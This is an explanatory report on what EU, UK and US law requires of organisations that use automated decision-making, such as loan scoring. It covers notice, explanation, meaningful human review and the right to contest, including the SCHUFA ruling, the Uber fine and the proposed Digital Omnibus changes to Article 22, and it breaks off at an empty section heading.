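# Human control and explanation in automated decisions: what the law requires and how to design for it

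## What the laws demand and where the demands come from

Automated decision-making means using software to make all or most of a decision about a person, such as whether to grant a loan, interview a job applicant, pay a benefit or suspend a driver's account. Lawmakers began to give people rights against such decisions in the late 1970s, first in France and later across the European Union. The White House published similar recommendations in 2022, and the EU added further rights in its AI Act of 2024. The wording varies a good deal, but most of it comes down to four demands that people can make of an organisation deciding about them: to know that a machine is involved, to get an explanation, to have a human take part, and to contest the result.

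Suppose a lender receives 10,000 loan applications a month. Its model scores every applicant and recommends refusing 2,000 of them. Of those 2,000 refusals, 200 are mistakes that the lender would not have made with complete and correct information. For example, a credit file may have merged two people with the same name, or the form may have had no box for a kind of income the applicant has. The lender does not know which refusals are mistakes and is unlikely to find out on its own, because refused applicants have no chance to show that they would have repaid. For each refused applicant, there is a one in ten chance that the refusal was a mistake, but the applicant cannot tell from a letter that gives no reasons.

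### Four demands, and who owes them

Suppose that one of the 2,000 lives in the EU and wants to know what they can ask of the lender.

The first demand is notice, because people who do not know that a model scored them have no reason to ask about it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), places its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, which here is the lender. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, Articles 13, 14 and 15 require the controller to disclose that automated decision-making is taking place.

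The AI Act places a parallel duty on the deployer, defined as an organisation using an AI system under its own authority (quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing). Here the deployer is again the lender. The duty covers high-risk systems, meaning AI in uses that the Act lists as dangerous to safety or rights. Credit assessment is one of these uses, according to the National Law Review. Article 26(11), reproduced by activemind.legal, extends to systems that "assist in making decisions", so the lender must disclose its use of the model even if an employee signs off every refusal.

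An explanation has to tell the applicant what part the model played in the refusal and why the refusal followed, whereas notice only discloses that a model was involved. The GDPR requires "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Article 86*, as published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires the deployer to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The lender therefore has to explain both how much the score counted and why it was low. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

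The two laws differ most in how they require human involvement, and this is where a designer can most easily go wrong. Article 22(3) of the GDPR lets the applicant request human intervention from the controller, and a person then has to respond. The AI Act requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" (springlex, *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*). Those people monitor the system, but the applicant has no right to their help and may never learn that they exist. A lender could therefore have a well-staffed oversight team and still give refused applicants no way to reach a person.

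Article 22(3) of the GDPR also gives people the right to express their point of view and to contest a decision, which means to challenge it and have it reconsidered. These rights apply only to solely automated decisions, those taken without meaningful human involvement. The AI Act has no equivalent right to contest a decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable consumers to challenge the decision effectively. That is a sensible reading of the explanation's purpose, but the challenge itself has to rest on some other law.

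None of the four demands applies to the company that made the model. If the lender bought its scoring software, the seller is the provider, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* defines as the organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The provider supplies instructions for use, and the lender, as deployer, must follow them. The applicant deals only with the lender, so the lender must explain a model it did not build. It should therefore secure the information it needs when it signs the contract. A lender that builds its own model and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer.

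The obvious beneficiary is the person the lender makes a decision about, whom the GDPR calls the "data subject". This group is wider than the 2,000. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000), an analysis of the GDPR's predecessor, the 1995 directive, describes someone who applies to a bank's automated loan service and gets an offer that looks good. The borrower doesn't know that the program ignored personal details that would have led the bank to lend more on better terms. Under the directive, the bank could have owed this borrower no safeguards, because it had granted the request. The GDPR has no such exception, though the decision must still affect the person seriously enough.

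The 2,000 do not all benefit equally. An explanation can help the 200 spot the error, and it may show some of the other 1,800 what to change before they apply again. The right to contest helps only those who use it. BEUC argues that explanations also benefit the public, because without them deployers work with too little scrutiny.

The reviewer, the employee who checks, confirms or changes what the system recommends or has decided, needs a different interface from the applicant's. Applicants see one decision, about their own life, and have had no training in reading it. They also know things that the lender does not, for instance that the unpaid card belonged to someone else with the same name. They therefore need reasons in plain language and a way to answer them. A reviewer sees many cases and knows the lender's rules and probably how the model tends to score, but knows each applicant only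 through a file. The reviewer therefore needs the evidence behind the score, whatever the applicant has sent in, and a control that changes the outcome.

### From a French statute to the AI Act

France enacted the earliest of these rules in January 1978. The final text appears in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), which the upper house of the French parliament adopted that December. The law barred courts from basing a decision that assessed a person's conduct even partly on an automated profile, but public authorities and companies could use one as long as it was not the sole basis for their decision. Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and to contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing whose results an organisation held against them. This right applied even when the decision was not fully automatic, so in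 that respect it was broader than the GDPR's right to contest. If someone disputed an entry in a file, the organisation had to prove it was correct, unless the information had come from that person or with their agreement.

By Bygrave's count, fewer than a handful of countries, Spain and Portugal among them, had a comparable rule before the EU adopted its Data Protection Directive in October 1995. Article 15 of the directive required member states to grant people a right not to be subject to decisions that had legal or otherwise significant effects and rested solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness. A directive binds governments but leaves them to draft their own laws, so the results differed. Belgium prohibited such decisions, while Norway, which also implemented the directive, gave people a right that they had to invoke.

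Article 12 of the directive added a right to know the logic involved. Bygrave concluded that an organisation must therefore understand and document its system's logic, recording at least which categories of data count and what part they play. Bygrave was less hopeful about Article 15, comparing it to a house of cards because the whole right fell away if any one of its conditions failed.

The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018 and binds organisations directly, kept most of those conditions in Article 22 but strengthened the protections that apply when they are met. The directive had named only one example of a safeguard, arrangements for putting one's point of view, and the GDPR adds human intervention and the right to contest the decision. Authorities have also begun to impose large fines. In October 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million, according to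 the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer reviews, and had told drivers too little about it. The case began with 171 French drivers, whose complaints went to the commission set up by the 1978 law. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

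The White House published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022 as a nonbinding white paper. People sometimes call it an executive order, but the executive order on AI is a separate document that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. According to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for credit scoring and similar uses until December 2027. The amended *Article 113* postpones only certain sections of the Act, which do not include the right to an explanation.

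| Text | Legal force | Demands it contains | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| French data processing law | Binding in France | Explanation, human involvement, contest | Enacted January 1978 |
| EU Data Protection Directive, Articles 12 and 15 | Bound member states to pass national laws | Explanation, human involvement; a chance to give one's view, but no express right to contest | Adopted October 1995; GDPR replaced it in May 2018 |
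| GDPR, Articles 13–15 and 22 | Binding across the EU | All four, for solely automated decisions | 25 May 2018 |
| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | None | All four, as recommendations | Published October 2022 |
| AI Act, Articles 26 and 86 | Binding across the EU | Notice, explanation, human oversight by the deployer's staff | Explanation: 2 August 2026. Notice and oversight: 2 December 2027 |

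### The reasons for the rules, and the case against them

When the European Commission proposed the directive in 1990, it wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them. In a passage Bygrave quotes, it worried that powerful institutions would decide solely on the basis of a person's "data shadow". Bygrave sees a concern for dignity behind this and suggests that being judged by a machine can sometimes be an injury in itself. If that is right, all 2,000 refused applicants have a grievance, and a better model that cut mistaken refusals from 200 to 20 would not address it.

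The same machine also judged the 8,000 successful applicants, so an objection based on dignity should apply to them too. The Commission did not seem concerned about them. In 1992 it accepted that a lender could approve loans on an automatic score alone, and suggested that after a negative score the lender might delay its final answer until it had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. That position makes more sense as protection against harmful mistakes than as a defence of dignity.

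BEUC's main argument is also about correcting errors. Consumers who cannot see why a decision went against them cannot challenge one that is wrong or discriminatory. On this argument, the rules matter because of the 200, and the case for them weakens as the model improves.

Rijo gives another purpose, which is to keep a human answerable for decisions that change lives. The Commission gave a similar warning in 1992, that a computer's output looks so objective that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. The warning is sound, but it also casts doubt on human involvement as the remedy. If people tend to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias, an employee added to the process may simply approve the output. Answerability requires meaningful review by someone with the authority, competence,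 information and time to change the outcome.

Review of that kind is slow. At ten minutes a file, rereading 2,000 refusals a month takes about 333 hours, the work of roughly two full-time employees, and applicants wait in the meantime. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which postponed parts of the AI Act, describes the compliance burden as "heavier than expected". However, it attributes this to late technical standards and late national arrangements, so it is poor evidence that explanation and review are themselves too expensive.

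The worry about accuracy is more serious. Suppose that the reviewers rescue half of the 200 mistaken refusals and also reverse one in ten of the 1,800 sound ones. They have then corrected 100 mistakes and made 180 new ones, and the lender ends up with 280 wrong outcomes among these applicants where the model alone would have left 200. Reviewers who catch half the mistakes come out ahead only if they wrongly reverse fewer than one sound refusal in eighteen. (This counts a bad loan and a wrongful refusal as equally costly, which neither the lender nor the applicant is likely to accept.)

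The strength of the objection depends on what information the reviewer has that the model lacked. An employee who rereads the same form and credit file has little basis for disagreeing with the score and may well do worse than the model. But if an applicant contests the refusal and sends proof that the unpaid card belonged to someone with the same name, the reviewer has a new fact that rereading the form and file would not have revealed.

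## Deciding whether a decision is covered in the EU and the UK

An applicant who can prove that the unpaid card belonged to someone else still needs a way to show that proof to a person. Article 22 of the GDPR provides one, but only for the decisions it covers. The lender has to determine which of its decisions are covered before it designs a letter or a review screen.

The lender asks, in this order, whether there is a decision about a person, whether the decision rests solely on automated processing, and whether it has a legal or similarly significant effect. If all three answers are yes, the lender may not take the decision unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. These exceptions are narrower when the decision uses sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

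### Finding the decision

The refusal letter plainly communicates a decision. But before the letter goes out, the software produces a score and a recommendation, and the score may come from another company.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The Court's interpretation of EU law binds national courts. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells scores to banks. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused consumer loans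 to applicants with low scores almost every time.

The Court's reasoning was practical. If only the bank's refusal counted, the agency could tell applicants that it decides nothing, and the bank could tell them that it does not know how the score came about. So if the lender buys scores from an agency and turns down nearly everyone below a cut-off, the agency needs an Article 22 exception of its own. (A company that only sells scoring software, and never handles the applicants' data, is in a different position.)

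### When human involvement counts

An obvious way around the word "solely" is to have an employee press a button at the end. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of EU data protection authorities that the European Data Protection Board replaced in 2018, tried to prevent this in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (usually cited as WP251), which it adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018.

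Under WP251, a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". An employee who routinely applies the machine's output without any actual influence on the result does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In its data protection impact assessment, the written risk analysis that the GDPR requires for risky processing, the controller should also record how far people are involved and at what stage.

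WP251 sets no minimum time per case, but the time available limits what a reviewer can consider. One full-time employee, working about 160 hours a month, has less than five minutes for each of the lender's 2,000 refusals. That may be enough to check a form for an obvious mistake, but probably not to compare the form with a credit file and a letter from the applicant.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard in April 2023, in cases drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over alleged fraud and said that employees in a specialist risk team had reviewed the decisions. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court did not, because Uber had failed to show that the employees' part was much more than symbolic. For instance, Uber had not established what qualifications or knowledge the employees had. In the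 Ola case, the court also treated automated fraud scores and earnings profiles as decisions covered by Article 22, although neither was a dismissal.

The Uber ruling matters for anyone building a review system because it put the burden of proof on the company rather than the drivers. Uber had to show that its review was real, and an organisation chart with a risk team on it was not enough. A lender in the same position would want records of what each reviewer saw, how long the file was open, and what the reviewer changed and why.

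If reviewers usually agree with the model, a regulator could not tell from the agreement rate alone whether they are careful, and would have to look at individual files. Of the lender's 2,000 recommended refusals, 1,800 are sound, so a perfect reviewer would still confirm 90% of them. A reviewer who caught half the mistakes and wrongly reversed nothing would confirm 95%. Agreement in every case is stronger evidence of a problem. If a reviewer found none of the 200 mistakes, either they were not really reviewing the cases or the files lacked the information needed to disagree.

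### How serious the effect must be

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's legal position, for example by ending a contract or denying a benefit that the law grants. Other effects count if they are similarly significant. The Working Party suggested looking at whether the decision could significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether the impact would be prolonged or permanent, and whether it could lead to exclusion or discrimination.

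Refusal of credit is an easy case because Recital 71 of the GDPR, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a covered decision. It also lists online recruitment without human intervention.

Approvals are harder to classify than refusals. A card limit of €1,800 instead of €2,000 probably falls below the threshold, but a higher interest rate on a 25-year mortgage probably meets it, even though the borrower received the loan. The lender should therefore sort its products by how seriously a worse outcome would affect the applicant. If it tests only refusals, it will miss some decisions that Article 22 covers.

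### A prohibition or a right to object

Article 22(1) gives people "the right not to be subject to" these decisions. For years lawyers disagreed about whether the lender must avoid making them in the first place or only has to stop when someone objects. Under the second reading, it could automatically refuse all 2,000 applicants and respond only to those who complained.

The wording gives that reading some support. Article 22 is in the chapter on the rights of the data subject, next to the right to object, and most rights in that chapter depend on a request. But the reading makes the exceptions almost redundant. If automated refusals were lawful until someone objected, a lender would have no reason to seek explicit consent from anyone who had not objected. The reading would also protect only people who knew that the decision about them was automated.

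The Working Party treated Article 22(1) as a general prohibition, and in SCHUFA the Court of Justice also described it as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the affected person invokes it. The lender therefore needs an exception in place before the system makes its first decision.

The Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber on 21 August 2026. According to the European Data Protection Board, the authority treated Article 22 as a prohibition that Uber had broken, and it also penalised Uber for telling drivers too little. French drivers had complained to a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, which passed the case to the French regulator. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

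*Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) compares the fine with Uber's worldwide turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. The GDPR caps fines of this kind at 4% of turnover, or roughly €1.78 billion for Uber. The fine is about 1.85% of turnover, a little under half the maximum. The published decision does not divide it between the two findings, missing human review and poor information.

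The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said of the deactivations, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." The word "first" matters for design because even drivers who lost access only temporarily stopped earning through Uber at once, and a review a week later would not have restored that week's work. Uber has since ended the practice. Until a court rules on its appeal, the case is better evidence of how a regulator reads Article 22 than of what the article means.

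### The exceptions and sensitive data

Lenders will usually rely on contractual necessity, and whether it applies depends on how strictly one reads "necessary". Under WP251, processing is not necessary if the controller could reach the same goal by other effective and less intrusive means. The Working Party accepted that a very large volume of cases can make routine human involvement impractical. But the lender would need only about two full-time employees to reread every refusal, and a regulator might well ask why it does not hire them. Reviewing all 10,000 applications would take about ten employees, so the lender has a better argument for automating approvals than for automating refusals.

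The exception for decisions authorised by law applies only where EU or national law permits the automated decision and lays down suitable safeguards. Recital 71 gives the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as an example. A general law on credit may not be enough. In SCHUFA, the German court doubted that Germany's provision on scoring met the standard, and the Court of Justice left that question for the German court to decide.

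A form can record explicit consent with a clear statement and a box to tick, but the consent must also be freely given, and applicants who can get a loan only by ticking the box have little choice. The consent would be much easier to defend if the lender let applicants choose between an automated answer in a minute and an employee's answer within a few days, on the same terms. The lender would then need employees to decide applications from the start, which it may have hoped to avoid.

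Any permission this gives the lender is conditional. Where it relies on a contract or on consent, applicants keep their Article 22(3) rights, and a human can intervene after the decision. If no exception applies, no later review, however good, makes the automated decision lawful.

Even stricter rules apply to sensitive data, which the GDPR calls special categories. These include data about health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. A solely automated decision may use such data only if the person has given explicit consent or a law permits the use for reasons of substantial public interest, so contractual necessity alone is not enough. In either case, suitable safeguards must be in place.

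The rule on sensitive data can apply to a lender that never asks about health, because the bank transactions its model uses may include payments to a clinic, a union or a church. In August 2022 the Court of Justice held, in a Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, that information from which someone could infer sexual orientation counts as sensitive data. The lender should therefore check what its inputs reveal as well as their labels, and remove any that reveal sensitive information if it cannot meet the stricter conditions.

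### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data laws. The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a negotiating draft from May, shows the Commission's wording alongside the member states' changes. The Commission's proposal would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that controllers may take them only where an exception applies. It would also have let a controller rely on contractual necessity even if a human could have taken the decision.

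Opponents objected mainly to the first change. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes it as a move away from a general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also objected that the Commission was abandoning a ban with limited exceptions.

That objection is logically weaker than it sounds, because a rule that a lender may automate "only where" one of three conditions holds still forbids automation in all other cases. The rule would also have removed the ambiguity about whether people must invoke the article. But the article's opening words would no longer have given people a right.

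The change to contractual necessity matters more in practice. At present, the two employees the lender could hire count against its claim that automation is necessary. Under the Commission's wording, they would be irrelevant. Industry argues that a strict test leaves almost nothing within the exception, because a human could take almost any decision if a company spent enough. That is a fair criticism of the strictest reading. But if the test ignores the human alternative altogether, the word "necessary" excludes little when a company prefers software because it is cheaper.

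The Council of the European Union, which represents the member states, kept the old structure of Article 22 and moved the loosening of the rules elsewhere. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed the removal of the change to that structure. In April the presidency explained the next draft in the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). That draft kept both the prohibition and the "rights-based nature" of the article, as several governments had demanded. The presidency also said it had considered the joint opinion on the package from the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor.

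The easier necessity test then appeared in recital 38. Under the May draft's wording, a controller is not barred from automating a decision just because a human could also take it. Where several equally effective automated solutions exist, the controller should choose the less intrusive one. The lender would therefore have to compare its model only with other models, not with an employee. The comparison under WP251 is wider and covers any effective and less intrusive means, which can include review by an employee.

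A recital can guide a court's reading of an article but cannot override it. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticized the Council's approach to the package for trimming the statute, expanding the recitals and giving regulators more interpretive power. That criticism is partly justified for Article 22. A lender that relied on recital 38 to dismiss its reviewers would be betting that judges will use the recital to soften the word "necessary" in the article.

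The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft mandate from June, ends recital 38 in the same way as the May version. Governments did not approve it then. Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an account by the Czech industry association AAVIT. The member states' ambassadors agreed a mandate on 21 October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*).

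Some provisions changed considerably between the April draft and the October mandate. The draft dropped a proposed article on using personal data to develop and run AI, but *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a new article on the same subject in the mandate. The wording of Article 22 may also have changed, so anyone planning around it should use the text in the mandate itself, document 14756/26.

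Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament adopts a position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. A joint draft report by two of its committees largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). But members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, described the camps as still far apart in October. For now, the lender has to design for Article 22 as it has stood since 2018.

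### When the AI Act applies

Under the AI Act, by contrast, coverage depends on what the organisation uses the system for, whether or not a human takes part in the decision. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include recruiting and managing workers, admitting students, assessing eligibility for public benefits, and evaluating individuals' creditworthiness. The credit category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. Software that deactivates drivers' accounts could well fall under worker management, which also covers monitoring performance and ending working relationships.

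A system on the list can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task such as sorting documents. The exemption does not apply to any listed system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things about them such as their finances or reliability. The lender's model profiles applicants, so it is high-risk whether it refuses them by itself or only advises an employee.

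The amended timetable for the EU AI Act delays the human oversight requirements until December 2027, but the right to an explanation in Article 86 already applies. The Council gave the timetable final approval at the end of June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

The text of Article 86 suggests that the right to an explanation applies even while the rest of the high-risk regime is on hold, because it refers directly to systems listed in Annex III, and that list already exists. A lender could object that the right makes little sense without the rest of the regime. It may have a better argument if its model is older, because Article 111, a transitional rule, exempts many high-risk systems that were in use before a cut-off date until someone significantly changes their design. But that exemption is a poor basis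 for a product plan because it ends with the next significant redesign, and it doesn't reduce the lender's duties under the GDPR, so it is safer to build the explanation now.

### The UK's separate test

The UK kept the GDPR as domestic law after leaving the EU, and for several years the UK version of Article 22 closely resembled the EU one. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026. The UK has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act.

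Article 22A of the UK GDPR defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", whereas the EU has left the definition largely to guidance and courts. Anyone judging whether the involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. To be covered, the decision must still have a legal or similarly significant effect.

The largest change is that the general restriction in Article 22B covers only significant decisions that use sensitive data. If it uses only other data, a lender may refuse applicants automatically without showing contractual necessity or asking for consent. It still needs an ordinary lawful basis for using their data. It cannot rely on the new basis of "recognised legitimate interests", a short list of purposes, such as preventing crime, that Parliament has exempted from the usual balancing exercise.

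Article 22C then requires the lender to have safeguards that give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Under Article 22D, the Secretary of State can make regulations about which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful and which effects count as similarly significant.

| | EU: GDPR Article 22 | UK: Articles 22A to 22D |
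|---|---|---|
| Solely automated significant decision, no sensitive data | Forbidden unless necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent | Allowed, with safeguards |
| Meaning of "solely" | Left to guidance and courts | No meaningful human involvement; the extent of profiling is relevant |
| Sensitive data | Explicit consent, or a law serving substantial public interest | Explicit consent; or substantial public interest, where the decision is also necessary for a contract or the law requires or authorises it |
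| Human intervention and contest | Required where the controller relies on a contract or consent; otherwise the authorising law sets the safeguards | Required for every solely automated significant decision |
| Who can refine the test | Courts, and authorities through guidance | Courts, and the Secretary of State through regulations |

For refused applicants in Manchester, the practical difference between UK and EU law may be smaller than the legal difference. They can obtain a review after the decision, as applicants in Munich can if their lender relies on a contract. But the Manchester lender never has to justify automating the refusal. It also has more scope to dispute how the law treats scores it buys from other companies, because British courts may take SCHUFA into account but do not have to follow it. A British lender that offers loans to people in the EU must also meet the EU test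 for those applicants.

### Three versions of the same lender

Suppose now that the lender uses its own model and no sensitive data, and recommends 2,000 refusals a month as before.

In one version, no employee sees the applications. The refusals are fully automated decisions with a significant effect, so in the EU the lender needs an exception. Contractual necessity is doubtful because two employees could do the work. Explicit consent is easier to defend if applicants have a real option to have a person decide instead. With a valid exception, the lender may refuse applications automatically and offer human review afterwards. Without one, all 2,000 refusals are unlawful, including the 1,800 that were sound. In the UK, the lender needs no exception but must provide the safeguards. The AI Act does not forbid this version, because human oversight of a system does not require a person to make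 every decision.

The lender might add a reviewer who opens each file and confirms every refusal, so that a human is involved on paper. If the reviewer has no real influence, the legal answer in both the EU and the UK is the same as with no reviewer. The lender is probably worse off than before, because it is paying for the review and, believing itself outside Article 22, is unlikely to have asked for consent, written a proper notice or built a way to contest the refusal. If its letter tells applicants that an employee assessed their case, it misleads them about how the decision was made.

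The third lender gives the reviewer the applicant's evidence, enough time and a control that changes the outcome, and its records show that reviewers set the score aside when the file justifies it. Its refusals are not solely automated, so it needs no exception in the EU and the UK safeguards do not apply. SCHUFA leaves some doubt if reviewers rarely depart from a low score. The gap that worried the Court arose because one company knew how the score worked and another refused the loan, whereas this lender both knows how the score works and makes the lending decision. A court might therefore decline to extend the ruling to this lender, but that is not certain.

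In this version, the applicant has no right under Article 22 to ask for another person to intervene or to contest the result, because a human took a real part in the refusal. Article 86 of the AI Act can still entitle the applicant to an explanation, since it covers decisions based on a high-risk system's output even when an employee takes them, but it provides no appeal. If the reviewer overlooked the merged credit file, the applicant must rely on the lender agreeing to look again or on another right, such as the GDPR right to have inaccurate data corrected.

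Many real systems combine these versions. The lender might automatically refuse the 500 applications with the lowest scores and send the other 1,500 to reviewers. The 500 automatic refusals still need an exception in the EU and safeguards in the UK, however carefully the reviewers handle the rest. The software should record which route each application took, because the rights that the letter must offer depend on it.

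## Deciding what applies in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. An American lender can use a model to reject all 2,000 applicants without asking for their consent or showing that automation is necessary, and no federal law requires it to offer them a human reviewer. Credit laws from the 1970s do require it to give reasons, and some states are adding their own duties. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the best-known American text on the subject, adds no legal duties, but it covers notice and human review in more detail than most of the laws.

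### What the Blueprint recommends

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) contains five principles, two of which concern explanation and human review. Its recommendations apply to any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to important services, including credit. They apply whether or not a human takes part, so they cover all three versions of the lender.

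Under the principle "Notice and Explanation", the lender should tell applicants about the model before or while it affects them, and should name both itself and the organisation that designed each component. The lender should give the explanation with the decision or soon afterwards, even when the score was only one input. It would therefore still need to explain the score if an employee signed the refusal.

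The explanation should also fit its purpose, its audience and the level of risk. An applicant preparing an appeal needs a fuller explanation than one who is curious about how scoring works, and a reviewer or outside expert needs a different one. The White House office recommended user testing to check whether people can find an explanation, read it quickly and act on it. The organisation may simplify the explanation, but only in a scientifically supportable way.

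Where the stakes are high, the office wanted organisations to use only fully transparent models, whose behaviour they can explain in advance. This standard would rule out many models that need a separate technique to explain each result. The examples are criminal justice and some public-sector settings, so a lender could argue that the standard does not apply to it. Whether it applies depends on a risk assessment, which the lender would probably write itself.

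The principle "Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback" contains an opt-out and a fallback. Applicants who opt out have a human handle their case instead of the model. The fallback is for people who have already run into an error or want to contest a decision. The opt-out applies only "where appropriate", which depends on what people can reasonably expect in the context. The lender should give short, clear instructions for opting out and should not disadvantage people who do.

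How quickly a human must respond depends on the harm. If a system can withhold wages or cause an immediate financial penalty, human review should be available immediately or, where possible, before the harm occurs. Uber's drivers lost income as soon as the company deactivated their accounts, so they would have had a strong claim to such prompt review. Most loan applicants can wait a few days, unless they would lose a house purchase by waiting.

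Everyone who operates the system or interprets its output should receive regular training, including on how to counter automation bias. The organisation should also keep checking whether human involvement leads to appropriate results. This check is useful because reviewers who reverse too many of a lender's sound refusals can produce more wrong outcomes than the model would alone.

When a review overturns a decision, the organisation should also apply the new decision throughout the system, undo the consequences of the old one, and try to prevent the same error from recurring. In one of the Blueprint's examples, hospital software confused a patient's medication history with a dog's. The patient tracked down the explanation but still went without pain relief, because the doctors were afraid to use their authority to override the system.

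The Blueprint is not binding. According to its disclaimer, it is not US government policy, does not interpret any statute and creates no enforceable right. A lender or a federal agency could ignore every recommendation without breaking the law. Following all of them would not be a legal defence, because existing statutes may require something different.

### What survives for federal agencies

President Trump's Executive Order 13960, signed in December 2020, set principles for the government's own use of AI, such as that agencies should be able to understand their systems and should publish inventories of them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 went further and told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the agencies on the president's behalf, to write detailed requirements. Such requirements govern what agencies do with AI, so an applicant refused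 by a private lender cannot use them against the lender.

Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, describe the memos of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) as a bridge between the principles in executive orders and agencies' daily practice. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually cited as M-24-10, turned several of the Blueprint's recommendations into requirements. Agencies using AI that affected people's rights had to notify those people of adverse decisions, give them access to human review and let them opt out in favour of a human. Each duty had exceptions, mostly for cases where it was impracticable.

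President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The memo stayed in effect for about ten more weeks, until OMB's director replaced it on 3 April with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The new memo relies partly on the 2020 order, which remains in force.

The new memo, M-25-21, replaces the old memo's separate categories for risks to rights and risks to safety with a single category of "high-impact" AI, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. Human oversight does not take a system out of the category, so an agency cannot avoid it by adding an employee who approves everything. The agency could still argue that the output is only a minor factor in the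 decision.

Suppose a federal agency uses the lender's model to run a loan programme. Loans are on the memo's list of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. The agency must therefore test the model before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and train the people who act on its output. It must also provide suitable human oversight and, "when appropriate", give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency that already has an appeals process can extend it to decisions made with AI.

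Agencies no longer have to notify people individually or offer a general opt-out, though they must still let people opt out of pilot programmes when possible. The lack of individual notice also weakens the appeal, since applicants may not know that a model scored them. Most agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year, but this helps journalists and lawyers more than it helps a refused applicant.

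Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they follow these practices, and they must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if they find that it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver. Intelligence agencies are exempt. The memo gives the public no rights, so an applicant could not sue over a missing appeal under the memo alone.

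Other laws may still require an explanation. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires notice and a hearing before the government ends someone's welfare benefits. A government agency that lends money directly is a creditor, with the same duty to give reasons as a private lender.

### The reasons a lender must give

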